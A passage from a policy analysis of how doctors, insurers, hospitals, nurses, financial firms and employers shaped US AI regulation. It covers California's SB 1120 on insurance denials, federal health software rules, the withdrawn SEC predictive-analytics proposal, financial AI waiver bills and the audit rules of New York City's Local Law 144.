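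In the letter, the insurers asked the committee to remove the whole paragraph, including the requirement that a licensed professional make the decision. They got part of this. The amendments the committee printed for its July 2 hearing leave out the specialty phrase, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) confirms that the Assembly deleted it. But the licensed-professional requirement stayed, and the final limits on software were stricter than June's. By late August, the same analysis listed 21 supporters and no opponents.

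This is good evidence that the insurers influenced the text. They had made their request in writing before the bill changed, the deleted words were the ones they had complained about, and they then ended their opposition. None of the bill's supporters had an obvious reason to want the clause gone. Becker may have decided on his own that the clause had too little to do with AI to be worth a fight with the insurers, but even then their opposition would have been part of the reason he dropped it.

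The change to the discrimination clause is harder to credit to the insurers. The June list of protected traits included predicted disability, expected length of life and "other health conditions". A tool that judges medical necessity can't ignore a patient's health conditions, so the wording had the same kind of flaw as Idaho's test for bias in risk scores. Any careful lawyer would have wanted the wording changed, and the parts of the insurers' letter that the committee quotes don't mention it.

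No legislator voted against the bill at any stage. Its official history, the California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2024), records votes of 37–0 in the Senate, 76–0 in the Assembly and 40–0 when the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28.

### What each side got

The ban on denials by software built on existing California law, which already said that "no individual" other than a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional could deny care on grounds of medical necessity. The act made clear that software could not do so either. Its rules on the tools themselves were a larger change. An insurer must now base a tool's output on the patient's own records, let regulators inspect the tool, and review its results periodically. The state's managed-care regulator expected the law to produce about 20 extra enforcement referrals a year.

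Hospitals supported the doctors. In *SB 1120 (Becker) — Request for Signature*, Kathryn Scott, a senior vice president of the California Hospital Association, asked Newsom to sign the bill (Scott 2024). She criticized insurers' "over-reliance on automated claims processing" and wrote that AI should support care planning by a qualified clinician, not replace it. If a law had applied that rule to hospitals' own software, her members would probably have asked what counts as replacing.

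The doctors clearly influenced the bill, since they sponsored it and the final act kept its central idea, but they may not have had to overcome much resistance. By 2024 the lawsuit against UnitedHealth was in the news, and federal rules from 2023 already barred Medicare Advantage plans from deciding medical necessity with software that ignored individual circumstances. The medical association said the bill adopted federal guidance. Insurers already following such rules for their Medicare customers gave up little by following them for others.

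Insurers may also have seen that "a human must decide" is an easy rule to satisfy on paper. California's police chiefs supported a bill under which a face match alone could not justify an arrest, and it would have left nearly all their searches unaffected. Similarly, an insurer can keep its software if a doctor signs each denial, and a doctor with a long queue may sign without reading much. KFF describes a Labor Department case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk, with no individual review, which ended in a settlement that set up a fund for patients. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history, but a regulator would have to look at individual files to learn whether that happened.

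Newsom signed the law more than two months before UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, was killed on December 4, so public anger after the killing can't explain it. Palo Alto Online's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* links the killing to greater scrutiny of insurers' denials. The killing may have helped similar bills the next year.

### The states that followed

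Illinois also passed a law in 2024, and four more states followed in 2025. The *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), from the consulting firm Manatt Health, counted 45 bills on insurers' AI in 2026, six of which had become law by about midyear. *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from the industry network RISE, counts more than a dozen states with such rules. The exact number depends on whether one includes laws on billing. Some of the main rules are listed below. The 2026 entries come mostly from a law firm's review, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan 2026), and the 2025 entries mostly from the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

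| State | Year | Main rule for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2025 | The medical director must personally review each denial based on medical necessity |
| Maryland | 2025 | The tool must use the patient's own clinical information and be open to state audit |
| Nebraska | 2025 | AI output can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care |
| Alabama | 2026 | Decisions must rest on the patient's history, and insurers certify this every year |
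| Georgia | 2026 | AI may take part in decisions, but a licensed provider must approve each denial |
| Utah | 2026 | Insurers must disclose AI use, and reviewers must use independent judgment |
| Washington | 2026 | No denial by AI alone, and insurers report how many denials AI assisted |

Some of these laws closely resemble California's. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) shows that Maryland's uses SB 1120's phrase "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Washington's requires insurers to apply their tools "fairly and equitably", which is also California's wording. But Silverboard and colleagues trace the Alabama and Maryland laws to the federal guardrails for Medicare Advantage, which California had also drawn on. Two laws with a common source will look alike even if neither drafter read the other's text, so resemblance to SB 1120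 overstates the influence of California and its doctors.

The version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) that the House passed said that AI "may not be used to deny a claim". According to the Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175* (Arizona State Senate 2025), the text that replaced this ban requires the insurer's medical director to review every denial that involves medical necessity, and bars the director from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. The new rule may be harder to evade than the ban, because a regulator doesn't have to prove that a program counts as AI, and the rule also covers recommendations from outside contractors. Doctors backed this bill too. In *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), the Arizona Medical Association says that it introduced the bill, and celebrates its taking effect on July 1, 2026.

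The reporting rules in Washington and Maryland may matter more than the bans. Maryland insurers must now tell the state every quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether software played a part, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise. This gives regulators a way to notice rubber-stamping without reviewing every file.

These laws do not cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. Large employers usually pay their employees' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them, and a 1974 federal law, ERISA, generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. Insurers therefore have less at stake in state legislation than the size of their business suggests.

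Congress could also undo the state laws. The Trump administration has proposed that federal law override "cumbersome" state rules on AI while leaving general consumer protection alone, and KFF treats it as an open question whether the insurance laws would be overridden. Meanwhile, under a pilot program in six states, the federal government itself hires technology companies to use AI in deciding whether traditional Medicare will cover certain services.

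### Two federal rules on clinical software

Hospitals must answer for their own software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which covers nearly all hospitals and most doctors. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

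The rule is aimed at tools like the childbirth calculator described in the California committee's analysis of SB 1120. Developed in 2007, the calculator helped doctors estimate whether a woman who had had a cesarean could safely give birth vaginally the next time. A 2017 study found that it predicted lower chances of success for Black and Latino patients than for white ones, and doctors performed more cesareans on them as a result. Under the rule, a hospital that used such a calculator today would have to identify it, and then drop it, replace it or change how doctors use the result.

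The search for suspect inputs misses some tools. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system had spent less on them as a result of their having less access to care. Such a tool can do this even if race is not one of its inputs. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital could only see the problem if it knew what the developer had trained the tool to predict.

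Hospitals can rarely work this out for themselves, because they buy most of their software. In late 2023 the federal office that certifies electronic health records, usually called ONC, finalized a separate rule meant to help. It took effect at the start of 2025. Developers of certified record systems must tell users how a predictive tool was designed, developed, tested and evaluated, and how to apply it. People in the field call these disclosures model cards. Developers must also manage the risks of the tools they supply. Certification lets a product qualify for federal incentive programs, so large suppliers can't easily do without it.

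Much like Colorado's first AI act, the two rules make developers responsible for explaining the tools and hospitals responsible for watching for discrimination. The department said it could consider what the developer had told a hospital about a tool when judging whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable.

### What the hospitals asked for

In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the developers' half of this arrangement. The proposal, known as HTI-5 and summarized in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software and revise seven. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model-card requirements. The agency said the changes would cut costs for developers and providers. It also argued that nobody had published evidence that the disclosures improved care, for instance by leading a hospital to withdraw a poor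 algorithm. That was a demanding standard for a duty that had been in force for less than a year.

The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, praised much of the proposal but wanted to keep the model card requirement. In its February 27 letter, *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026), it said hospitals had told it that the requirement was "one of the few examples of transparency standards" that helped them choose and install AI tools. It called the "black box" nature of algorithms one of the main barriers to adopting them.

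In the same letter, the association asks ONC to keep several other duties on software suppliers. The agency wanted to drop all 13 criteria on privacy and security. The association objected that this would "inappropriately shift risk and cost to providers", because suppliers would start charging extra for features that certification had made standard. The association also wanted developers to keep testing products in real clinical settings and reporting the results.

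The letter is more critical of duties on hospitals. Under a separate 2024 rule, a hospital that obstructs the sharing of patient records can lose three-quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payments. The association calls the penalties excessive and asks the government to repeal them. It was also wary of a proposal to add AI systems to the definitions behind that rule, and asked for more guidance first. The same letter therefore defends regulation when suppliers have to comply and objects to it when hospitals do.

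This position is reasonable as well as convenient. If HTI-5 becomes final as proposed, hospitals will still have to look for biased tools under section 1557, which the proposal would not change, but suppliers will no longer have to tell them what those tools contain. A large hospital system could require that information in its contracts, but a rural hospital with only one available supplier probably could not. The letter doesn't mention section 1557, but a compliance officer reading the two rules together would easily see the gap.

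Doctors took the same side. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, wrote to the agency that dropping the requirements "would weaken trust in clinical AI", according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. Doctors risk being blamed for following a bad AI recommendation. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) cites the association's figure that two-thirds of clinicians use AI in their work.

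On the other side was the administration, which wanted less regulation of AI in general. The savings would go first to software developers. In August 2026 The Regulatory Review still described HTI-5 as a proposal, so the disclosure duty remained in force for the time being. If a final rule keeps the model cards, hospitals and doctors will both have a fair claim to some of the credit.

### Nurses

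Hospitals use software that scores how sick each patient is, and managers can use the scores to decide how many nurses a ward needs. Most staff nurses neither buy the software nor choose when to use it, and a nurse who thinks a patient is sicker than the score suggests may have to dispute it with a manager. Nurses' unions therefore have reason to worry about hospitals as deployers of AI.

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has campaigned against such systems. In April 2024, members of its California affiliate protested against AI outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco. Kaiser runs both hospitals and a health plan, so it uses AI on both sides of the SB 1120 dispute. The doctors' bill passed its first committee that month. Its 21 listed supporters included the Service Employees International Union, which also represents many hospital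 workers, but not the nurses' union. This doesn't mean that the nurses disagreed with the bill, since SB 1120 protects a clinician's judgment against an insurer and their complaint was about their employer.

The model cards don't address that complaint either. A nurse might learn from one that the developer tested a tool on patients unlike hers, but she would still have no right to refuse to use it. Hospitals want suppliers to disclose more, which would leave decisions about the tools to the hospital. A union wants its members to have a say in those decisions.

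Nurses, doctors and probably most patients agree that software should not pass for a clinician. Delaware passed a law in April 2026 that bars any nonhuman entity from holding a license as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, or using those titles. The California Medical Association followed SB 1120 with a 2025 bill against marketing chatbots as licensed medical professionals. Utah is already running a pilot in which AI renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor. Idaho and Iowa considered bills to license autonomous AI providers, though Manatt Health expected neither to pass in 2026.

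### Judgment or money?

The guess about who asks for rules fits these cases fairly well. Doctors asked for limits on insurers' software that could overrule their decisions, and nurses protested against hospitals' software that could overrule theirs. Insurers resisted only one clause, and hospitals asked for rules on everyone else's conduct but not their own.

Financial interests would predict many of the same positions. An insurer that denies a claim overrides the doctor's judgment and also deprives the doctor or hospital of a payment. Nurses' unions care about professional judgment, but a program that lowers the estimate of how many nurses a ward needs also threatens their members' jobs. The model cards are a better test of motive because they don't directly affect what anyone is paid. Doctors and hospitals defended them, which is some evidence that they care about professional judgment,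 although they would have written the same letters if they feared being sued.

Billing software may be a better test of doctors' motives, because there doctors and hospitals are the ones using AI on insurers. KFF notes that programs that write up a visit can also help providers pick billing codes that pay more. Indiana's 2026 law restricts both sides. Insurers can't use AI alone to "downcode" a claim, meaning to pay it at a lower rate than the doctor billed, without a professional reviewing the patient's record. Providers can't submit claims prepared by AI without a human check. A North Carolina bill would go further and ban software designed to produce unsupported higher codes. If doctors mainly want to be paid, they should support the limits on insurers and oppose those on themselves, but if they are defending human judgment in general, they should welcome both, as they welcomed SB 1120.

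Liability will divide the groups differently. When an AI tool gives bad advice and a clinician follows it, the developer and the hospital can argue that the clinician should have overridden it. A California bill of 2026, AB 2575, would have taken that argument away from developers and deployers. A Missouri bill would have done nearly the opposite, making excessive reliance on AI a form of malpractice. Manatt Health's midyear review found that no state had yet passed a law on liability for AI tools in 2026. Hospitals share an interest here with the software companies whose disclosures they want to keep, while doctors and nurses, who would take the blame if the argument succeeded, are on the other side.

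## Finance: investment firms, banks and rules on automated decisions

Hospitals and doctors defended federal rules on the software they buy, but investment firms' trade groups opposed a proposed federal rule on the software the firms use on their customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers and investment advisers, proposed the rule in the summer of 2023 and withdrew it in June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office. The next month, members of Congress introduced a bill that would let financial firms ask for waivers from existing rules.

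### Old conflicts in new software

Brokers and advisers have long had reasons to give advice that suits themselves. A broker who earns commissions makes more when customers trade more often. An adviser who charges a percentage of the assets under management earns more when a client moves retirement savings into an account the adviser runs. Existing law handles many of these conflicts through disclosure. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires brokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers to find their conflicts and then disclose, reduce or remove them. Advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interest.

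The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) argued that software worsens the old problem of conflicts of interest. A firm can send conflicted advice to all its customers at once through a chatbot or phone notifications. An algorithm may also drift toward recommending whatever earns the firm more, without anyone intending it. The agency doubted that disclosure would work, since an accurate account of a complicated, changing algorithm would be long, technical and hard for investors to follow.

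The proposal therefore did not let firms remedy conflicts of interest by disclosing them. A firm that used "covered technology" with investors would have had to check it for conflicts, including in reasonably foreseeable uses, determine whether any put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, and eliminate those that did or neutralize their effect. It would also have had to put its procedures in writing, describe the technology's main features, review all this at least once a year and keep records for SEC examiners. The commissioners voted 3–2 to propose the rule, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles.

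### One prompt in a trading app

A hypothetical trading app can send each of its 100,000 customers one of two notifications. The first says that options on a popular stock are moving fast. Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, and many expire worthless. The second invites the customer to check their savings plan. The broker earns $2 from each options trade and almost nothing from the savings message. If everyone gets the first message and 3 percent respond with one trade, the broker makes $6,000. If those 3,000 customers lose an average of $15 each, their losses total $45,000. A program that picks messages to maximize revenue will soon send the options message to nearly everyone.

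Under the proposal, the broker would have examined what the program takes into account and found that this included the broker's own revenue. To judge whether that put the firm's interests ahead of its customers', it could have run an A/B test, a method the SEC suggested. One group of customers would get messages from the program, and another would get messages from a copy that ignores revenue. If the first group traded options far more and did worse, the conflict would be harming customers. The broker could then eliminate the conflict by taking revenue out of the program's goal, or neutralize it by giving each customer's stated aims so much weight that revenue no longer changes which message she gets. Customers who want to trade options could still hear about them.

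The case is harder if the broker has the program maximize clicks instead of revenue. Exciting messages get more clicks, and clicks lead to trades, so the program may keep pushing options even though nobody told it to make money. The SEC's staff could reasonably have called clicks an interest of the firm. But nearly every business wants customers to open its messages, and a firm would have had to guess how much of that was allowed.

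### When a spreadsheet is covered technology

The definition of covered technology took in any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". Firms objected that this reached ordinary spreadsheets. They were right, since the SEC gave a spreadsheet as one of its own examples:

| Technology | Covered? | Reason |
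|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that uses past market correlations to recommend a mix of assets | Yes | It guides an investment choice |
| Program that picks research reports for a customer from her browsing history | Yes | It can influence what she buys |
| Licensed language software that drafts advertisements for the firm's services | Yes | It steers people toward the firm |
| Web page that shows a balance and past performance | No | It only informs |
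| Chatbot that resets passwords | No | It has no effect on investing |
| Program that predicts approval for an affiliate's credit card | No | It has no effect on investing |

The breadth mattered because firms would have had to do the paperwork before anyone had found harm. A small advisory firm might have 40 spreadsheets that feed into its advice. Most would probably contain no conflict, but the firm would have had to check each one to find out, describe it and review it again the next year. If each spreadsheet took five hours, a figure invented for illustration, the work would take one employee 200 hours a year, or five weeks.

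The SEC drafted its definition broadly because technology changes quickly and firms could have argued about whether their software met a definition limited to machine learning. But a narrower rule could also have avoided that argument. Arizona's 2025 law on insurance denials regulates the decision itself. The SEC could similarly have regulated prompts that push customers to trade, whatever produced them, without covering the adviser's spreadsheet.

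### What firms and investors told the SEC

Much of the argument took place before the SEC proposed a rule. In January 2021, small investors using trading apps helped drive up the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer, and Congress held hearings on the apps. That August the SEC asked for comments on behavioral prompts, game-like features and similar designs. It received more than 2,300, some of them on a short form for ordinary investors.

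The trading app Robinhood answered that conflicts of interest were nothing new in finance and that investors can cope with them if firms disclose them properly. SIFMA, the securities industry's association, and the Investment Adviser Association generally opposed new rules on these practices. SIFMA later fought parts of Colorado's AI rules. Morgan Stanley's wealth management business was more flexible. It pointed to existing protections but suggested that, if the SEC wanted more protections, it should adjust current rules without tying them to a particular technology.

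Investor advocates replied that existing rules did not adequately cover the trading apps. A law clinic at Pace University that represents small investors reported that novices took notifications and lists of top-moving stocks as advice, and that live price alerts led them to trade more. The association of state securities regulators wanted the SEC to explain when a prompt's effect on behavior makes it a recommendation. One investor, a professional game designer, wrote that friends who had taken up day trading through the apps "talk more like gamblers than actual investors".

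Robinhood's own letter supported the advocates on one point, noting that Regulation Best Interest does not apply to self-directed trading, where customers choose their own trades. So the industry could not cite that rule to show that existing law covered the apps' prompts, except where a prompt amounted to a recommendation. General bans on fraud still applied, but they don't usually cover misleading emphasis.

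An SEC case against Charles Schwab, settled in 2022, can support either side. The SEC alleged that Schwab advertised a computer-run portfolio with no fee while holding part of customers' money in cash, which earned income for an affiliate. The firms could argue that the SEC caught this without a new rule. But the case was about a failure to disclose, so if Schwab had clearly disclosed the arrangement, the SEC would have had a much weaker case and customers would have held the same cash. The 2023 proposal would have required Schwab to address the conflict of interest rather than only disclose it.

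The proposal "proved extremely controversial", according to freewritings.law (2025), a securities law blog. 401k Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* quotes the Insured Retirement Institute, an annuity trade group, as having "strongly advocated for the withdrawal or significant revision" of proposals including this one, which it criticized for broad and prescriptive compliance burdens. Opponents also made a legal objection, that the SEC had too little authority. In 2010 Congress had let it restrict "certain" conflicts of interest and sales practices, and they argued that this did not extend to a rule that covered nearly all of a firm's software and did not accept disclosure as a remedy for conflicts.

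### The withdrawal

On June 12, 2025, the SEC formally withdrew the proposal. The notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future rule on the subject will need a new proposal. A revival would therefore be slower, because the agency would have to ask for comments again.

The change of administration is the simplest explanation for the withdrawal. The SEC withdrew fourteen proposals that day, on subjects as different as shareholder votes and the definition of a stock exchange. *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers* (Mikkelson and Occhipinto, 2025) describes a "dramatic priority shift" under the new chairman, Paul Atkins. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers* notes that nine days earlier Atkins had told Congress that the agency would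 consider how regulatory burdens build up. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* reports that most observers already doubted that the new Commission would adopt them. The proposals would have been withdrawn that day even if the industry had not lobbied since 2023.

To judge the influence of lobbying, it matters more that the SEC never adopted the proposal than that it later withdrew it. Comments closed on October 10, 2023, and the commissioners who had voted for the proposal kept their majority for another 15 months. In that time they adopted other rules that the industry strongly opposed, including one on climate disclosure. By the summer of 2024, the SEC's published agenda listed a new proposal on predictive analytics instead of a final rule, so the agency was retreating from its first text before the election, most likely because of critical comments.

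A federal appeals court also helped the proposal's opponents in June 2024, when it struck down SEC rules on private funds and held that one of the two provisions behind the software proposal protects only retail customers. The proposal also covered investors in private funds, so the SEC would have had to narrow it regardless of what SIFMA or anyone else wrote. The comments probably ended the rule's best chance of adoption, but the record isn't enough to separate their effect from the court's. The election then ended any chance of a revised version.

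### A bill to waive the rules already in force

The withdrawal left existing rules as they were. On July 29, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to loosen them, the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Promote AI in Financial Services* (2025) lists four sponsors in each chamber, two from each party, including French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee. AGORA's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, records an earlier version that expired when the previous Congress ended.

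The bill would require seven agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Reserve, to set up "AI Innovation Labs". A bank, broker or other regulated firm could apply to test a product that makes substantial use of AI. The firm would name a regulation it wanted the agency to waive or change, propose another way of meeting it, and explain how the test would serve the public, help the business and avoid risk to the financial system. If the firm showed that it more likely than not met these conditions, the agency would have to approve the test. The bill excludes insurance.

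The deadline favors applicants. An agency would have 120 days to decide on a waiver application and could give itself 120 more. If it still had not decided, the waiver would take effect automatically. Tests would last at least a year. The agencies would report the results to Congress every year without naming the firms.

Under the bill, agencies would still supervise approved tests. They could act against fraud and "unsafe or unsound" practices, and for other purposes they could enforce the waived rule in the form the firm had proposed. They could also ask a court to stop a test that put consumers in immediate danger.

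In late 2025, 64 civil-rights, consumer and technology groups wrote to Congress against the bill. Potter's *California advocates fight for more oversight of AI* describes the bill as letting firms use AI without oversight or enforcement. That overstates its effect, because agencies would keep some powers. An advocate quoted in the story linked the bill to the Sandbox Act of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, which would offer similar relief in every industry.

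A narrower and stronger objection is that waivers could make some statutes harder to enforce. The bill lets firms seek waivers of regulations, not of the statutes behind them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still ban discrimination in lending, but its implementing regulation requires lenders to keep consumers' applications for 25 months. If a lender obtained a waiver of that requirement, examiners would have far less evidence of whether it was complying with the ban.

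In 2026 supporters of the waivers attached them to the CLARITY Act, a large cryptocurrency bill, as section 10509. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported in August that civil-rights, labor and consumer groups wanted the Senate to remove them. In another letter, sent on September 14, Common Cause and eight other organizations (2026) warned that the tests could erode fair-housing and fair-lending protections, and cited research in which commercial chatbots steered Black homebuyers toward areas with less economic opportunity. The ACLU (2026) said companies could seek waivers of any financial regulator's rules, including those on privacy and civil rights. It also joined a coalition letter that CDT's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) announced on September 15, the day of the vote.

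The Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act that day by 49 votes to 50 (Williams, 2026, *Trump-Backed Crypto Bill Crashes Into Senate Roadblock*). The letters do not explain the result well. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) attributes the defeat to Democrats and a handful of Republicans, and the headline concern was crypto. It is also unclear how much the banks wanted the waivers, since Law360's *Crypto Bill Faces Wide Criticism Ahead Of Initial Vote* lists banking organizations among the critics of the final draft, even though the bill contained section 10509.

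In December 2026 the waivers remained stalled. In November, supporters were still trying to win over Democrats, and Senator Cynthia Lummis said the bill closed a loophole on digital tokens that Democrats had raised (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). The current text and Rounds's separate bill will both lapse on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins. One crypto executive expects no progress until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*, 2026).

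### Two cases for federal preemption

Waivers would loosen federal rules, but lenders and employers also face a growing number of state rules. In 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House version covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it would have protected both banks that score loan applicants and the companies that sell them the software. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

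Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 to limit state AI laws, though an order can't cancel a state statute by itself. In June 2026 two House members released a bipartisan draft of a national standard that would replace state laws, according to PYMNTS's *House Members Propose Replacing State AI Laws With National Standard* (2026).

Developers and deployers both complain about the patchwork of state laws, but for different reasons. A developer sells much the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the terms for the whole country. Developers also say the patchwork slows American companies in competition with China. A lender has to apply different state rules to individual decisions. It may need one notice for a rejected applicant in Denver, another elsewhere, and staff who know which states give a right to human review.

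Preemption can therefore help AI developers without helping lenders. If Congress overrode only state laws on how companies build and test models, developers would get most of what they want, but lenders would still have to give Colorado applicants notices and reviews. A national standard could even be worse for lenders than the state laws if it moved testing duties from developers to them.

Banks also have a legal argument that developers lack. Federal law displaces a state consumer finance law that "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's use of its powers, and federal examiners visit those banks regularly. These banks can therefore argue for one set of supervisors instead of two. The argument doesn't fit all lenders, because state-chartered banks lack some of a national bank's protection and finance companies that aren't banks have none. Developers asking Congress to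 displace state laws can't point to a long-standing federal regulator as a substitute. Employers in general fall somewhere between banks and developers, because federal law bans discrimination in hiring but no examiner routinely checks for it.

### Why supervised firms ask for deemed compliance

A heavily supervised firm usually gains more by asking legislators to treat it as already compliant than by asking them to pass no law. The request takes less lobbying, because the firm doesn't have to defeat a popular bill, and it is easier to defend in a hearing, because the firm can point to examiners and records. It may also give the firm an advantage over competitors, the kind of benefit that George Stigler thought would lead industries to welcome regulation. For example, if a new AI law binds an online lender but counts a bank as compliant, the online lender must pay a cost that the bank avoids.

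The request is reasonable if existing supervision covers the harm that the new law is meant to prevent. For banks, the two main candidates are the guidance on model risk and the fair-lending laws.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the agency that supervises national banks issued guidance on models, which they defined broadly enough to include most credit-scoring software. The agencies told banks to keep a list of their models, to have people other than the builders test them, and to watch for models that stop working. This is more than most employers do with hiring software, and it supports the banks' claim that somebody already checks their systems. But the guidance is mainly meant to protect banks from losses and bad decisions caused by faulty models, and an accurate model can still be unfair.

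Suppose a bank's model approves 70 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants. It predicts that 5 percent of borrowers will default, and 5 percent do, so a tester looking for errors would find no problem. Suppose another model would approve 68 white applicants and 55 Black applicants of every 100, with a default rate of 5.1 percent. An accuracy check would not lead the bank to look for that second model.

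Regulators and courts have long read fair-lending law as covering disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule falls harder on one group without good justification. Under that reading, a bank might have to explain why it didn't use a second model that was nearly as accurate as its first and much less unequal. Lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons, a duty that many AI laws are only now creating for other businesses. Banks therefore have a good argument that, for credit decisions, a state AI law would duplicate many of the rules they already follow.

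The argument weakens if federal agencies stop enforcing those laws. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. A state legislator might accept federal examiners as a substitute for state rules on bias, but not if the examiners have stopped looking for bias. The waiver bill creates a similar problem, because trade groups would struggle to justify a state exemption by citing a federal regulation that their members have permission not to follow.

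A clause can be written so that firms lose its protection if their regulator's rules become too weak. Under Colorado's original 2024 act, banks would have lost their protection if federal supervision had become weaker than the state's rules. The clause for insurers had no such condition, so they would have kept their protection even if their own regulator had relaxed its rules.

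## New York City: employers and the hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144, which the New York City Council passed in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. It is still in force, but very few employers have published the audits. Banks can ask legislators to rely on the examiners who already check them, but most employers have no such examiner. In New York City they didn't need one, because the city's rules let each employer decide whether the law covered its hiring software.

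### What the law asks of employers

The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and applicants can't sue under it. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

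All these duties fall on the deployer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that most employers rent their tools from software companies, and that a city can regulate the employers within it but not developers based elsewhere. Neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the data used to train the software.

The law does not limit how much a tool's results can differ between groups. An employer whose tool rejects women far more often than men complies if it posts the numbers, though older discrimination laws still apply to the employer. The Council hoped publicity would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to look for fairer tools.

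### The impact ratio

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio, the main figure in the published results. For each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often.

Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a job, and the software passes 24 of the men and 12 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a rough sign that a hiring practice deserves a closer look. Under Local Law 144, this employer would publish the 0.75 ratio and could go on using the tool.

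The ratio can be lower for a small gap in selection rates than for a large one. Fred Oswald of Rice University told the department that the ratio falls below the four-fifths line when an employer selects 1.5 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, but not when it selects 76 percent and 95 percent, a gap of 19 points.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, warned that this measure could hide bias because employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

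Another problem is that the ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the department's example, software scores 168 people for "culture fit", and 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median. The Asian women's ratio is 0.33, and one more high scorer among them would raise it to 0.44. The final rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Because the cutoff is a percentage rather than a headcount, an auditor could omit the ratio for 1,900 people in a pool of 100,000, where it would be quite reliable, but would have to report it for a group of four in the pool of 168. The auditor must still publish the omitted group's size and rate, so a reader could work out the ratio.

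### Which tools count

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the department had to define "substantially assist". It published draft rules in September 2022 and a second draft in December, took comments on both, and adopted final rules in April 2023. Under the first draft, in the department's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), a tool counted only if the employer relied on its output alone, gave the output more weight than any other single criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached another way.

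| Subject | September 2022 draft | December 2022 draft | Final rule, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the output | The only factor, or weighted more than any other | Same | Same |
| Effect on human conclusions | Overrules or modifies them | Overrules them | Same as December |
| Auditor | Anyone not involved in using or developing the tool | Nobody with a job or financial interest at the employer or vendor | Same as December |
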